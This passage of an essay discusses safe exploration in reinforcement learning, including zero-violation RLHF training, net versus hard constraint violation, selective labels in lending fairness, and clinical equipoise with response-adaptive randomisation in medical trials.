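Developers often train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare answers and the developer adjusts the model towards the kind they prefer. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, November 2026) extended the zero-violation requirement to this kind of training. Every version of the model has to satisfy the limits on harm, including the altered versions that the method creates only to collect comparisons, since people see their answers too.

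The method starts from a model that meets every limit with room to spare. In each round, evaluators judge whether the model's answers are acceptable. The method uses these judgments to estimate how much room remains, then subtracts a margin of error. The evaluators also compare the model's answers with those of slightly altered versions, which shows what changes would help. The training objective includes a term that drops steeply as the room shrinks, which pushes the model away from the limits. No update may use more than half of the remaining room.

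Chen and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every version stays within the limits. One of their conditions is that a model close to some of its limits can always be changed to move it away from all of them at once. The proof would not apply, for example, if making answers less toxic always made them more deceptive.

Researchers tested the method on a language model with three billion parameters, using simulated evaluators and training only eight added parameters. None of the model versions it produced exceeded the limit on harm, whereas 43.5% of those produced by a rival method, which applies an adjustable penalty for harm, did. The rival method reached a helpfulness score of 2.94, compared with 2.74 for the safe method and 2.39 at the start. The result shows that the approach can work on a real language model, but developers usually train far more than eight parameters. The limit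 also applies to the model's average over many prompts, so a version that stays within it may still give some harmful answers.

### Without a safe place to start

All these guarantees depend on a safe starting point, and critics can reply that there may not be one. Li and colleagues answer that builders often have one. For a self-driving car, they suggest a cautious controller that follows fixed rules and strict speed limits. A hospital with years of records on a standard dose is in a similar position, but the developer of a new kind of system may have no such records.

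Li and colleagues also study what happens when the builders know less. If the hospital knows that the standard dose is safe but not how safe, the system gives only that dose until the observed rate is clearly below the limit. This keeps the system within the limit, but with the figures above, nearly 29,000 patients in a run of 100,000 would be treated before any could get the new dose.

If a safe policy exists but nobody knows which one it is, the system has to search for it and may breach the limit while searching. Li and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the total violation stays below a fixed amount however long the system runs, and that all of it occurs during this initial search. Liu and colleagues had a similar result in 2021, but for net violation, where cautious episodes offset harmful ones. A fixed total is reassuring for a system that will run for years, but it doesn't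 protect the patients treated during the search, so someone who holds the every-decision view can't accept it as a way of keeping the limit.

The system can also be left with no permitted way to learn. If the standard dose caused adverse events in 10% of patients, the formula would set the probability of trying an untested dose to zero, and the system could never discover that the new dose was harmless. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that its method eventually recognises good policies as safe, but only those connected to the starting set by a continuous path of safe policies. If drugs A and B are each safe alone but dangerous together, a system that can only replace A with B a little at a time will never get to B.

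Some methods extend the permitted set by assuming that similar actions have similar effects. If a 20 mg dose harms 4% of patients, and each extra milligram adds at most half a percentage point, then doses up to 32 mg stay within the 10% limit. But if each extra milligram actually adds two points, a 32 mg dose harms 28% of patients.

*Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) objects to a widely studied family of methods because they rely on a numerical bound on how irregular the unknown curve can be, and engineers currently have no way to derive that bound from what they normally know. In simulations, a wrong bound led to significant safety violations. A very cautious bound can leave the system with nothing new that it is allowed to try, as *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) explains. The 2025 paper argues that safety should rest only on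 assumptions that practitioners can interpret and check against what they already know.

*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) offers a partial answer. Its method estimates the bound from data, deliberately on the high side, and is still provably safe with high probability. But the proof assumes that the true curve's irregularity follows the same distribution as the irregularity of random curves the algorithm generates, and an engineer may find this assumption no easier to check.

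A defender of the every-decision view can accept that some systems have no permitted way to learn. On this view, builders without a safe starting point should use old records, simulations or laboratory tests, and should not let the system learn on people until they have one. This position is consistent, and it is close to ordinary practice for many medical uses. Plaut and colleagues doubt that such preparation is enough for more general systems, which will eventually meet situations that no laboratory prepared them for.

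### What the guarantee promises a patient

The guarantees hold only with high probability. Defenders can reply that reducing the risk of error takes relatively little extra data. In the dosing example, making δ, the permitted risk of error, a thousand times smaller would raise the number of patients who must try the new dose by only about half. However, δ covers only the risk of misleading samples. If the hospital starts to admit frailer patients, the old records may understate the danger, and a smaller δ won't correct that.

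A more serious weakness is that the limit applies to the policy as a whole. Suppose the new dose causes adverse events in 12% of patients. That exceeds the 10% limit, but the system may still give it to up to 71% of patients, because the standard dose brings the overall rate down to 10%. Every patient faces an acceptable risk before the random choice, but most then receive a dose that the hospital would not be allowed to give to everyone. The fair lottery for loans raised a similar difficulty, but an applicant who loses goes without a loan, whereas a patient who draws the wrong dose may be injured.

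Dragazis and Pacchiano (2026), in *Safety by Design*, limit the harm that actually occurs. In their dosing model, the harm from each dose must stay below a threshold with probability at least 1 − δ for each patient. A larger dose does more harm on average and also makes the harm less predictable. In the simplest case, where both grow in proportion to the dose, the largest permitted dose is

threshold / (pessimistic toxicity for this patient + allowance for chance variation).

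With a threshold of 1, an initial toxicity estimate of 3 and an allowance of 2, the first patient may receive at most one fifth of a full dose. If later data lower the estimate to 0.5 for a similar patient, the maximum rises to two fifths. The allowance never disappears, because a patient can react badly to a dose even when its average effects are well understood.

In the experiments, a rule that limited only expected harm let actual harm exceed the threshold in 13% to 24% of rounds, depending on the threshold. The rule that limited actual harm did so in 0.02%. The first rule doesn't guarantee anything about individual outcomes, so these results show how much the two guarantees differ, not that the first rule failed. For a side effect that either happens or doesn't, a limit on actual harm amounts to a much lower limit on the side effect's probability. A hospital that adopted such a limit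 with a δ of 1% could no longer accept an adverse event rate of 5%, even for the standard dose.

### Harms outside the limit

Dragazis and Pacchiano don't need a known baseline policy, because in their model a dose of zero does no harm. A zero dose causes no toxicity, but leaving a serious infection untreated may be the most dangerous choice, which is why trial ethics also requires a minimum of acceptable care. Their system would count the untreated patient as safe, because its measure of harm leaves out the infection. Every method described so far has the same gap. If a dose causes heart damage that appears ten years later, a system that records side effects for a month can stay within its limit in every episode and still harm thousands of people.

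Defenders have two replies. The first is to let people judge harm directly, as Chen and colleagues do, so nobody has to define in advance exactly what makes an answer harmful. This helps with harms that people recognise when they see them, but it can't reveal heart damage that nobody has noticed yet.

The second reply, from Plaut and colleagues, is to let the system ask for help. They consider irreparable harms, for which a low average risk is not enough. A system that takes a one-in-a-thousand risk of disaster at each of 1,000 independent decisions has only a 37% chance of avoiding disaster. Plaut and colleagues consider the problem hopeless if the system can learn only by trying actions itself, because an untried action might turn out wonderfully or disastrously. Their system therefore learns from a mentor, such as a supervising doctor. It asks the mentor what to do in unfamiliar cases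 and reuses that advice in similar cases later.

The paper shows that asking for help is not enough in general. In the worst case, a system that rarely asks is almost certain to cause a disaster, even if the mentor would always have avoided one. But the paper also proves that if the mentor's way of deciding is regular enough to learn under ordinary conditions, the system can ask less and less often while its total extra risk, compared with the mentor's, approaches zero. The system needs no baseline policy, no fresh starts and no record of costs.

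The system never observes the harm, so the proof holds for any kind of harm, even kinds nobody has specified. It does assume that advice that was good in one case is nearly as good in similar cases. But the system is only as safe as its mentor. If the doctor prescribes the dose that damages the heart ten years later, the system will learn to prescribe it too.

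## The case for judging the end result or the average

Keeping to a limit in every decision can leave people worse off. Under the strict rules of the last section, a hospital whose standard dose harms 10% of patients, the most its limit allows, can never try a new dose. If the new dose would have harmed only 4%, the rules would lead to about 6,000 avoidable injuries among the next 100,000 patients. Supporters of judging the end result or the average would let the hospital exceed the limit for a while, as long as its final policy, or its record over the whole run, is good enough.

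### A short trial and a long run

Say the hospital gives the new dose to 1,000 patients, then uses whichever dose did better for the rest. If the new dose harms 16% of them, the trial injures 60 more people than the standard dose would have. If it harms 4%, the hospital prevents about 6,000 injuries across all 100,000 patients. Assuming these are the only two possibilities, the trial lowers the expected number of injuries even if the new dose has only a 1% chance of being better.

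The argument gets stronger as the run gets longer, because the trial does the same amount of harm while more people benefit from what the system learns. It is weaker where the strict rules still allow the system to learn, as they did when the standard dose harmed only 5% of patients. The argument also assumes that none of the mistakes is a disaster and that they eventually end, which may not be true of a chatbot under constant online fine-tuning.

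### What a refusal hides

When a lender refuses applicants, it never learns whether they would have repaid, a problem researchers call partial feedback or selective labels. An early error could therefore shut out group C for good. Supporters of the end-result view can argue that a lender who declines to explore leaves some applicants under a judgement it has never tested, and so isn't being cautious on their behalf.

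The error can last even when nobody is prejudiced. *On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning* (Komiyama and Noda, 2020) models a hiring market in which each firm wants the most skilled candidate and all firms share their records of past hires. The groups are equally skilled, but a reference letter or test score may mean something different in each, so firms must learn to interpret them separately for each group. If the early records happen to make the minority look weak, firms rarely hire from it and get little new evidence about it, a result the paper calls perpetual underestimation. When the groups are the same size, the market usually corrects itself, and the total loss from passing over more skilled candidates grows roughly with the square root of the number of hires. The expected loss grows in proportion to the number of hires when the groups differ in size.

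One remedy Komiyama and Noda study is a subsidy for hiring people whose skills are uncertain. It ends once the firms have enough data, so the total subsidy barely grows with the number of firms. Another is the Rooney Rule, which requires every firm to interview at least one minority candidate. This can deprive a skilled majority candidate of an interview, and they recommend using the rule only temporarily. The end-result view looks attractive in these cases because a brief departure from equal treatment can prevent a much longer period of inequality.

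A lender's records can also hide the problem. In the consumer lending data used by *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021), applications from disadvantaged regions made up 21.7% of the total but 19.7% of those funded. The lender saw defaults only on the loans it had funded, so its repayment records couldn't directly show whether the gap reflected real differences in risk.

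Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* that a lender can look fair among the people it accepts while being unfair to applicants as a whole. Equality of opportunity, for example, requires the lender to accept creditworthy people at the same rate in each group. If it accepts 80 of 100 creditworthy applicants from one group and 40 of 100 from the other, the true gap is 40 percentage points. But if the lender checks only its own borrowers, the acceptance rate is 100% in both groups, because every borrower was accepted, and the measured gap is always zero.

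Predicting how refused applicants would have done helps only if the predictions are accurate. If the lender refuses 60% of a group and its predictions for them are 10 points too low on average, its estimate of the group's repayment rate will be 6 points too low. Valdrighi and colleagues therefore reward their learner for exploring in ways that make the predictions more reliable. In partly simulated tests, their learner was nearly as fair and performed nearly as well as one that had data on every outcome.

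Exploration usually means giving up a fixed cut-off score. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) describes an earlier finding that a fixed cut-off may leave all later policies worse than they could have been, but a policy with enough randomness lets the lender find the best one. *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (2019) makes the same case for randomness, and reports that learning directly which decisions to make works better than building the best predictor from past decisions.

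### Approving everyone first

Bechavod, Ligett and colleagues (2020), in *Equal Opportunity in Online Classification with Partial Feedback*, work out how much exploration is needed for fairness between groups. In their model, loan applicants arrive one at a time from a fixed but unknown population, and a lender approves or refuses each one. The lender can approve any number of applicants, but sees whether they repay only if it approves them. Lending to someone who defaults and refusing someone who would have repaid count as equally bad errors.

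The fairness rule compares error rates. One version takes the share of creditworthy people whom the lender refuses in each group, and requires that

|refusal rate in group 1 − refusal rate in group 2| ≤ γ,

where γ is a small tolerance. Bechavod and colleagues mostly use the corresponding rule for applicants who would default and whom the lender approves, but their results cover both. The rates are those of the whole population, not just the people in the lender's records. For a run of T applicants, the lender then proceeds as follows:

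1. Approve roughly the first √T applicants, whoever they are, and record who repays.
2. Use these records to estimate each available policy's error rates, and keep only the policies whose gap between groups is close to γ or below it.
3. Choose among the remaining policies with a bandit algorithm, which still makes a small share of its decisions at random so that it keeps learning.

The opening phase is fair by this measure because a lender who approves everyone makes the same errors in every group. Bechavod and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the policy in every later round stays within γ plus a small extra gap. Regret against the best policy that stays within γ grows roughly with the square root of T.

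A lender who wants a smaller extra gap has to approve everyone for longer. Leaving aside constants and slowly growing factors, the options for a run of a million applicants look like this:

| Applicants approved at the start | Extra gap allowed between groups |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.2 percentage points |
| 10,000 | 1 percentage point |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1 percentage points |

Halving the gap takes four times as many approvals, and Bechavod and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on this trade-off in general. Their proof uses two populations so alike that a learner needs a long time to tell them apart. A policy that is fair in one is unfair in the other, so until the learner knows which one it faces, it must mostly approve everyone or refuse everyone.

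This strongly supports a duty to explore but gives weaker support for suspending fairness during learning, because the rule applies in every round, including the exploratory ones. FairBandits, the lottery algorithm described earlier, also explores while following its own fairness rule. Both approaches would avoid the greedy lender's mistake of dropping a group on almost no evidence.

The duty to explore conflicts more sharply with safety. Bechavod and colleagues also apply their model to decisions about releasing prisoners, where a court learns whether someone reoffends only by releasing them. The opening phase would release the first 1,000 people regardless of the danger they posed. That treats the groups equally, but a court with a strict limit on risk to the public could not do it.

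### Standards that depend on later knowledge

Even someone who wants every decision to be fair may not be able to say what fairness requires of the first one. The share of creditworthy women a lender refuses describes its policy across a population and cannot be determined from a single refusal. Calibrated fairness and the within-group rankings of Grazzi and colleagues also depend on facts the lender has not yet learned.

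A policy that is fair in each round may still be unfair over time. Valdrighi and colleagues cite earlier work showing this, and explain that decisions change the people they affect. For example, a lender might lend to the same share of each of two groups every year, although borrowers in one group have less savings and default more often after bad luck. Their credit records then get worse and fall further behind those of the other group.

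Some rules for single decisions would make early mistakes permanent. Gupta and Kamble (2018), in *Individual Fairness in Hindsight*, imagine a bank in a new market that knows only its applicants' ages and doesn't know whether older or younger people are safer borrowers. If the bank must treat similar people alike whenever they apply, then whatever it lends its first 18-year-old applicant, it has to lend every later one, even after learning that the amount was far too low or too high. Gupta and Kamble prove that, in all but trivial cases, regret under this rule grows in proportion to the number of decisions.

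Their alternative, fairness in hindsight, compares each applicant only with earlier ones. The bank may treat later applicants better than similar people before them, but not worse. It can therefore start with small loans to everyone and raise them for good risks once it knows who they are, and its average loss shrinks towards zero. The size of the first loans is hard to choose, because people of any age tend to repay very small loans, so the bank learns little from them, while larger ones commit it to lending at least as much to people who turn out to be bad risks.

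Fairness in hindsight still constrains every decision, so a supporter of the every-decision view could accept it, but they would have to give up the idea that the first applicants must do as well as the last. Gupta and Kamble make a good case that a learning system cannot guarantee this.

### Putting a price on harm

The end-result view is also built into the most common way of training systems under a limit, the adjustable price on harm mentioned in the last section. With R(π), C(π) and τ again standing for expected reward, expected harm and the limit, and λ for the price, the system tries to increase

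R(π) − λ(C(π) − τ).

After each episode, the method also changes the price:

new λ = the larger of 0 and λ + η(C(π) − τ).

The number η sets the size of each adjustment. The penalty per unit of harm rises when harm is above the limit and falls when harm is below it, though never below zero. Methods that work this way are called primal-dual because they adjust the policy (the primal variable) and the penalty (the dual variable) in turn. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, explain that engineers prefer these methods because they need less computation than the alternatives and suit large problems.

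The system may never settle on one policy. While the penalty for harm is low, the system chooses a rewarding but harmful policy. The penalty rises until a very cautious policy looks better, then falls again because the cautious policy is well below the limit on harm. Basic versions of the method can repeat this cycle indefinitely. Their designers can guarantee that the limit is met only on average over the training run, or by a mixture policy, which means picking one of the policies from the run at random and following it.

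A mixture of rules can meet a standard that none of the rules meets alone. Bechavod and colleagues give the example of one rule that approves all women and no men, and another that does the reverse. A lender who tosses a coin to choose between the rules for each applicant gives everyone an even chance. But if a system used the first rule all spring and the second all summer, the mixture would still pass the same test, even though men who applied in the spring had no chance of a loan.

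### Nine harms one week and one the next

Suppose a clinic sets a limit of 5 harms a week. Its system causes 9 in the first week and 1 in the second. Net violation adds up the differences from the limit and lets the good week offset the bad one:

(9 − 5) + (1 − 5) = 0.

Hard violation counts only the breaches:

4 + 0 = 4.

The formal definitions use the expected harm of each week's policy, so that luck doesn't affect the score. If η is 0.1, the penalty for harm rises by 0.4 after the first week and falls by 0.4 after the second. It is then back where it started, and the pattern can repeat. After a year of such weeks, net violation is still 0 and hard violation is 104.

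The obvious objection is that an unusually safe second week doesn't compensate the people injured in the first, because the later patients are different people. Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2024) make the same point about self-driving cars in *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization*. The cars can't make up for crashes by driving too carefully afterwards. Joseph and colleagues similarly object that a falling share of unfair decisions is no comfort to the people mistreated.

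Netting is reasonable when staying under a limit at one time makes up for exceeding it at another. An advertiser that overspends on Monday can still keep to its weekly budget by underspending on Tuesday. The drone battery in the last section is similar. But *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (Zuo, Wang and He, 2026) gives automated anaesthesia as a case in which a few severe breaches may do irreversible harm. The clinic's injuries are of this kind, so a net violation of zero is poor evidence that the clinic met its duty.

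The average also makes a poor target when conditions can change arbitrarily. A clinic that exceeds its limit in March can't know that April will be quiet enough to compensate. *Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs* (Yu, Wei and Lee, 2026) cites a proof that, under such conditions, no algorithm can keep its own net violation low and also perform nearly as well as the best policy that meets the limit only on average. The paper therefore compares its learner with policies that meet the limit in every episode.

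### Learning without offsets

Builders might accept the objection and still use net violation because they have no practical alternative. That excuse has become much weaker since 2020. Researchers showed that year that a method based on linear programming could keep hard violation growing only with the square root of the number of episodes, but Stradi and colleagues describe it as very slow in practice, and the faster penalty methods still had guarantees only for net violation.

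In *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2023), Müller, Ramponi and colleagues obtained the square-root rate with a more efficient method. It first gathers data by following a known, strictly safe policy, then uses a modified penalty that stops the system from oscillating. The 2024 paper by Müller and colleagues removed the need for a known safe policy. Its method reduces the oscillations by discouraging extreme policies and high penalty weights, and was the first primal-dual method with a proof that hard violation grows more slowly than the number of episodes. However, the proven bound still grew as the number of episodes to the 0.93 power. Later in 2024, Stradi and colleagues reduced this to the square root with an efficient primal-dual method that switches the penalty weight between zero and one fixed high value.

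Growth is called sublinear when a total grows more slowly than the number of episodes. The average breach per episode then shrinks towards zero, so the system can't keep exceeding the limit by the same amount in half of all episodes, as the clinic does. Sublinear growth also limits the number of bad episodes. If total hard violation over a million weeks is 1,000, at most 1,000 of those weeks can have exceeded the limit by one harm or more.

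Even when growth is sublinear, any particular week may be unsafe and the total may never stop growing. The rate of growth also matters a great deal. Ignoring constants, the square-root guarantee means that at most 1% of weeks exceed the limit by one harm or more once the run reaches 10,000 weeks. With the 0.93 power, it takes more than 10²⁸ weeks to guarantee the same. Müller and colleagues found that their method did better in simulations than this guarantee suggests, while the basic penalty methods kept breaching the limit throughout.

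Even the square-root rate would not satisfy Joseph and colleagues, because the total can keep growing while the average shrinks. Builders with a safe baseline policy can aim for no breaches at all, as the last section explained. The 2024 paper by Müller and colleagues argues that without such a policy, some breaches are unavoidable unless the builders make further assumptions, because nobody can know an action is unsafe until someone has tried it.

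Zuo and colleagues reduce the breaches further by aiming below the limit at first. The clinic might aim for 3 harms a week instead of 5, and relax the target as its estimates improve. The researchers prove that total hard violation then stays nearly constant however long the run lasts. But the system improves more slowly, with lost reward growing with the five-sixths power of the number of episodes instead of the square root. The safety margin has to shrink so slowly that halving it takes 64 times as many episodes. In their experiments, on small random problems with 20 states and 5 actions, the researchers multiplied the margin by 0.00001 because the margin in the proof was too cautious. The method still kept breaches close to zero, but earned slightly less reward than a rival method.

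Yu and colleagues extended the square-root guarantee for hard violation to problems with very many states, where rewards and harms can both change arbitrarily between episodes. *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (2025) had offered only a net guarantee for changing harms. Their method works as long as some policy meets the limit, even if none stays strictly below it. But when harms change arbitrarily, the method has to learn after each episode how much harm every possible action would have done. A lender who never finds out whether refused applicants would have repaid lacks that information. Yu and colleagues say that a modified version can learn from the chosen actions alone if the harms follow a stable pattern.

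For problems that fit these assumptions, the computation required is no longer a good reason to let safe weeks cancel harmful ones. Large neural networks mostly fall outside the proofs, and their developers may keep using simple penalties because those are easy to run. But whatever the training method, anyone who can estimate a system's harm week by week can add up the breaches without subtracting the safe weeks, and so find out whether an acceptable average hides a run of injuries.

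## The case for tying the duty to what is known

Doctors who run clinical trials regularly face the hospital's problem. They owe each patient good treatment now, but they can't find out which treatment is best without giving some patients one that turns out to be worse. The usual answer in medical ethics is that a doctor may assign treatments at random as long as nobody knows that one of them is worse. This is the evidence-relative view applied to medicine. A patient who gets the drug in the first month, before it proves inferior, is unlucky, but a doctor who gives it to a patient after the results are clear has failed in a duty.

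### One doctor's doubt

The legal scholar Charles Fried introduced this condition in 1974 and called it equipoise. In *Learning health systems, clinical equipoise and the ethics of response adaptive randomisation* (2017), the philosopher Alex John London explains that Fried meant uncertainty in the mind of the individual investigator. A doctor who is unsure whether drug A or drug B is better does not knowingly put a patient at a disadvantage by choosing between them at random.

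In *Equipoise and the Ethics of Clinical Research*, the bioethicist Benjamin Freedman (1987) called this standard theoretical equipoise and argued that hardly any trial could meet it. It holds only while the evidence for the two treatments is exactly balanced, and that evidence includes laboratory science, earlier cases and even a doctor's gut feeling. Investigators usually test a new treatment because it already looks promising, so the evidence is often unbalanced before the first patient enrols.

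Even a trial that began in perfect balance would soon lose it. The first pair of patients contributes as much to the final statistical result as the last pair, so an investigator who feels uneasy about enrolling people when the results are nearly conclusive should feel just as uneasy after the first pair. Freedman mentions a breast cancer trial that closed because it could not recruit enough patients. Its investigators attributed much of the difficulty to their own preferences between the treatments.

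In many trials, only an independent data-monitoring committee sees the results as they come in, so the doctors can remain honestly uncertain. Hiding the results this way does not help because, as Freedman argues, doctors also have a duty to find out whatever bears on a patient's treatment. He compares agreeing not to look at interim results to failing to call the laboratory for a patient's test results.

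### Disagreement among experts

Freedman's alternative, clinical equipoise, requires honest disagreement or uncertainty among expert clinicians as a group. A doctor may strongly prefer drug B and still enrol patients, as long as colleagues the doctor considers competent and responsible prefer drug A.

London gives the example of high-dose chemotherapy with a bone marrow transplant for end-stage breast cancer. Many doctors were convinced it was better than standard chemotherapy, while others thought it more likely to harm than to help. If no doctor was undecided, Fried's standard would forbid the trial that could settle the dispute.

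Freedman's second condition is that the trial must be good enough to settle the matter if it succeeds. This rules out experiments from which nobody would learn anything new. In *Is the concept of clinical equipoise still relevant to research?* (Hey, London and colleagues, 2017), the defenders of equipoise cite a review of 64 trials of aprotinin, a drug that reduces bleeding during surgery. The estimate of its effect had stabilised after 12 trials, and the other 52 exposed thousands of patients to inferior care for little scientific gain.

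Freedman also thinks investigators may run the trial even if they admit that they would want drug B for their own families. Doctors earn their licences by mastering knowledge that the profession has tested, and a hunch that would not convince their colleagues has no special authority over a patient's treatment. Clinical equipoise ends when the evidence is so strong that no open-minded clinician who had seen the results would still favour the losing drug. Disagreement that persists only because clinicians don't know the results does not count.

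### Any mixture of acceptable treatments

London uses clinical equipoise to work out what chances of getting each treatment a trial may give its patients. If an illness has three treatments, each favoured by a different group of experts, patients ordinarily get whichever one their own doctor prefers, and nobody thinks those doctors are doing wrong. London argues that if a doctor may give a patient any of the three with certainty, a trial may choose among them by lot at any odds, whether one in three each or 90%, 5% and 5%. He adds that a trial's design can still be inefficient or objectionable on other grounds.

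The same reasoning sets a minimum standard for the treatments in a trial. If no reasonable expert would give a patient treatment C while A is available, the trial may not include C, however small the patient's chance of being assigned to it. London calls this principle "no impermissible gambles".

London's principle conflicts with a safety method described earlier, which let the hospital give an untested dose to about 5% of patients because the average risk stayed within the limit. Under the principle, the hospital must first ask whether any informed expert would choose that dose for the patient. If none would, giving it to 5% of patients is as wrong as giving it to all of them. If some would, equipoise doesn't require the hospital to stop at 5%.

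The principle also limits the end-result view. The hospital could not justify 60 extra injuries during a trial by the 6,000 it might prevent later, unless some experts already had good reason to recommend the new dose. London bases this limit on equal regard, the requirement not to show less concern for some participants in order to advance science or help others.

Taken literally, the minimum would also rule out the first human test of any new drug, since no expert can yet recommend it as treatment. Heynemann, Lipworth and colleagues (2026) note in *Uncertainty and novel clinical trial designs in oncology* that researchers have traditionally expected equipoise in large comparative trials but not in first tests on people, which they judge by other standards. A hospital can therefore use clinical equipoise to choose among treatments that already have serious support, but the principle doesn't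 cover how a treatment earns that support.

It also leaves open who counts as a reasonable expert. London accepts that somebody has to decide when a shrinking minority no longer represents responsible medicine, and that minorities are sometimes right. He thinks a period of disagreement is useful. If every expert moved at once to the treatment with the best early results, a chance finding could lead the whole profession to settle on the wrong one, much as the greedy lender abandoned group C after one default.

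### The objection that research is not treatment

Franklin Miller and Howard Brody argued in *A critique of clinical equipoise* (2003) for abandoning the equipoise requirement, because the ethics of research differ fundamentally from those of treatment. A doctor's job is to do what is best for the patient, while a researcher's is to produce knowledge that will mostly benefit other people.

Miller and Brody (2007), in *Clinical Equipoise and the Incoherence of Research Ethics*, describe an ordinary double-blind trial. A coin toss decides which drug the patient gets, and the doctor hands it over without knowing what it is. No good doctor would treat a patient like that outside a trial, even if both drugs were acceptable, because doctors owe each patient an individual judgement. If the duties of treatment applied in full to research, all such trials would be wrong. Miller and Brody think many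 of them are ethical, so they conclude that investigators must have different duties from doctors treating patients.

They also separate two ideas that equipoise combines: that a trial should address an unanswered question, and that no participant should get a treatment known to be inferior. A trial that compares a new antidepressant with a placebo can satisfy the first and violate the second. Nobody knows whether the new drug works better than the placebo, but patients on the placebo go without existing drugs that work.

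Supporters of equipoise already let researchers take blood and perform lumbar punctures and biopsies purely to collect data. These procedures do the patient no good and carry some risk. Miller and Brody ask why a few weeks on a placebo should be forbidden if the risk is no greater.

They would replace equipoise with rules against exploitation. Research serves future patients, but the study must ask a valuable question, use sound methods and keep risks to participants reasonable. In the 2017 debate with Hey and colleagues, Annette Rid and Miller defend a similar framework that sets an absolute ceiling on risk.

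Hey and colleagues, who defend equipoise, reply that these frameworks require more altruism from patients than equipoise does and offer a less clear test. They also deny that equipoise depends on a doctor's role, because participants in a trial run by public health officials without any clinicians still have an interest in not receiving worse care for the sake of science.

This answers the complaint about doctors' duties, since anyone who experiments on people can owe them equal regard, but it doesn't explain the biopsies. Rid and Miller point out that the equal-regard version also permits risky research procedures while forbidding equally risky gaps in treatment, and its defenders in the debate give no reason for the difference. The objection is most convincing for mild conditions, where a short time without treatment does little harm. In the hospital's case, where the wrong dose can cause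 serious injury, a ceiling on risk and a ban on treatment known to be inferior would often lead to the same decision.

### Twelve newborns

Most trials fix the chance that a patient gets each treatment. In response-adaptive randomisation, researchers change those chances during the trial according to the results so far, which makes it the closest medical parallel to a bandit algorithm. *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials* (Robertson, Lee and colleagues, 2023) traces the method to a proposal from the 1930s, now called Thompson sampling, which engineers widely use as a bandit algorithm. In its basic form, if the results so far imply an 80% probability that drug A is better, the next patient has an 80% chance of getting drug A.

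The best-known early use was a 1985 trial in critically ill newborns with respiratory failure. It compared conventional treatment with extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO), in which a machine adds oxygen to the baby's blood outside the body. The researchers chose treatments by a rule called randomised play-the-winner, which works like drawing balls from an urn. In a simple version, the urn starts with one ball for each treatment. The researchers draw a ball, give the matching treatment and put the ball back. They then add another ball for that treatment if the baby survives, or one for the other treatment if the baby dies.

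A few results can greatly change the odds in this urn. If the first baby gets ECMO and survives, and the second gets conventional treatment and dies, the urn holds three balls for ECMO and one for conventional treatment. The third baby then has a 75% chance of getting ECMO, and that chance rises with each baby who survives on ECMO. If ECMO keeps succeeding, the probability that the next ten babies all get it is 3/13, or about 23%.

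The actual trial ended with 12 babies. One received conventional treatment and died. The other 11 received ECMO and all survived.

For the babies in the trial, the rule seems to have worked well, since only one of them got the treatment that looked worse. As evidence, the result was weak, because the entire case against conventional treatment rested on one baby, who might have been sicker than the others. Even if the treatments were equally good, a single death among 12 babies would fall on one particular baby by luck one time in 12. (That simple count ignores how the urn produced the groups.)

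The lopsided groups were one reason researchers ran a second randomised trial of ECMO, this time with fixed chances of receiving each treatment. Another group of critically ill babies therefore had their treatment decided by chance. Robertson and colleagues report that the papers on the two trials have over 1,000 citations, and that people still regard the first trial as a key reason not to use response-adaptive randomisation.

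The 1985 trial had trouble meeting Freedman's second condition, that a trial should be able to settle the dispute. A rule that quickly favors whichever treatment seems better protects the people already enrolled, but it may leave other doctors unconvinced, and someone then has to repeat the experiment. Designers can reduce this risk by giving every treatment an equal chance during an opening period before the odds shift.

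Response-adaptive randomisation remains uncommon, though regulators have accepted results from it. *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials* (Robertson, Sverdlov and colleagues, 2026) summarises three recent reviews, which used different search methods and found 19, 39 and 65 trials. Such trials provided pivotal evidence for the approval of lemborexant for insomnia and lecanemab for early Alzheimer's disease. However, reports of 71% of the 65 trials in the largest review did not clearly explain how the statistics were done.

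### What a lead in the results requires

When a trial raises patients' chances of being assigned drug A, its organisers seem to be saying that A is better, so critics ask how they can keep giving anyone drug B. Sim (2019), in *Outcome-adaptive randomization in clinical trials*, explains that the answer depends on which of two readings of equipoise one accepts. On the first, which he labels E1, any data favouring A immediately disturb equipoise and create a duty to give more patients A. On the second, E2, equipoise lasts until the evidence is strong enough to change what experts recommend.

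E1 is the more natural reason for adjusting the odds, but it supports more than an adjustment. Sim quotes the statistician Richard Royall, who argued that once the evidence requires a doctor to lower the odds of assigning drug B, the next patient must get drug A "not just with high probability, but with certainty". If A is 70% likely to be better and the trial gives it to 70% of patients, the other 30% still get the drug that their doctor thinks is probably worse.

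Supporters can say that most patients now get the better drug. Sim replies that this justifies harming a few to benefit the many, although the odds were supposed to be changed out of concern for each individual patient. The total number of patients on the worse drug may not fall either. A fixed trial with 200 patients puts 100 of them on the worse drug. If an adaptive trial needs 360 patients to reach an equally reliable answer and puts 30% of them on the worse drug, 108 patients get it. Whether adaptive trials need more patients depends on the design. London describes a consensus that they are less efficient when comparing two treatments, but they can be efficient when comparing several, and the largest review in the 2026 summary reported a 22% reduction in the required sample size.

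Royall's demand is consistent, but a learning system that followed it would have to use the greedy rule, and so could settle permanently on the wrong option. A hospital that accepts E1 must therefore either stop learning almost as soon as it starts or give some patients a treatment it believes it ought not to give.

E2 avoids this dilemma. London imagines an ideal health system in which each treatment gains or loses supporters among experts as results come in. If half the experts favour A, 30% favour B and 20% favour C, a patient sent to a random expert has those chances of getting each treatment. After good results for A, the shares might become 65%, 20% and 15%. The trial assigns treatments with probabilities that match these shares. The probabilities change with the evidence, but every patient still gets a treatment that a well-informed expert would have recommended.

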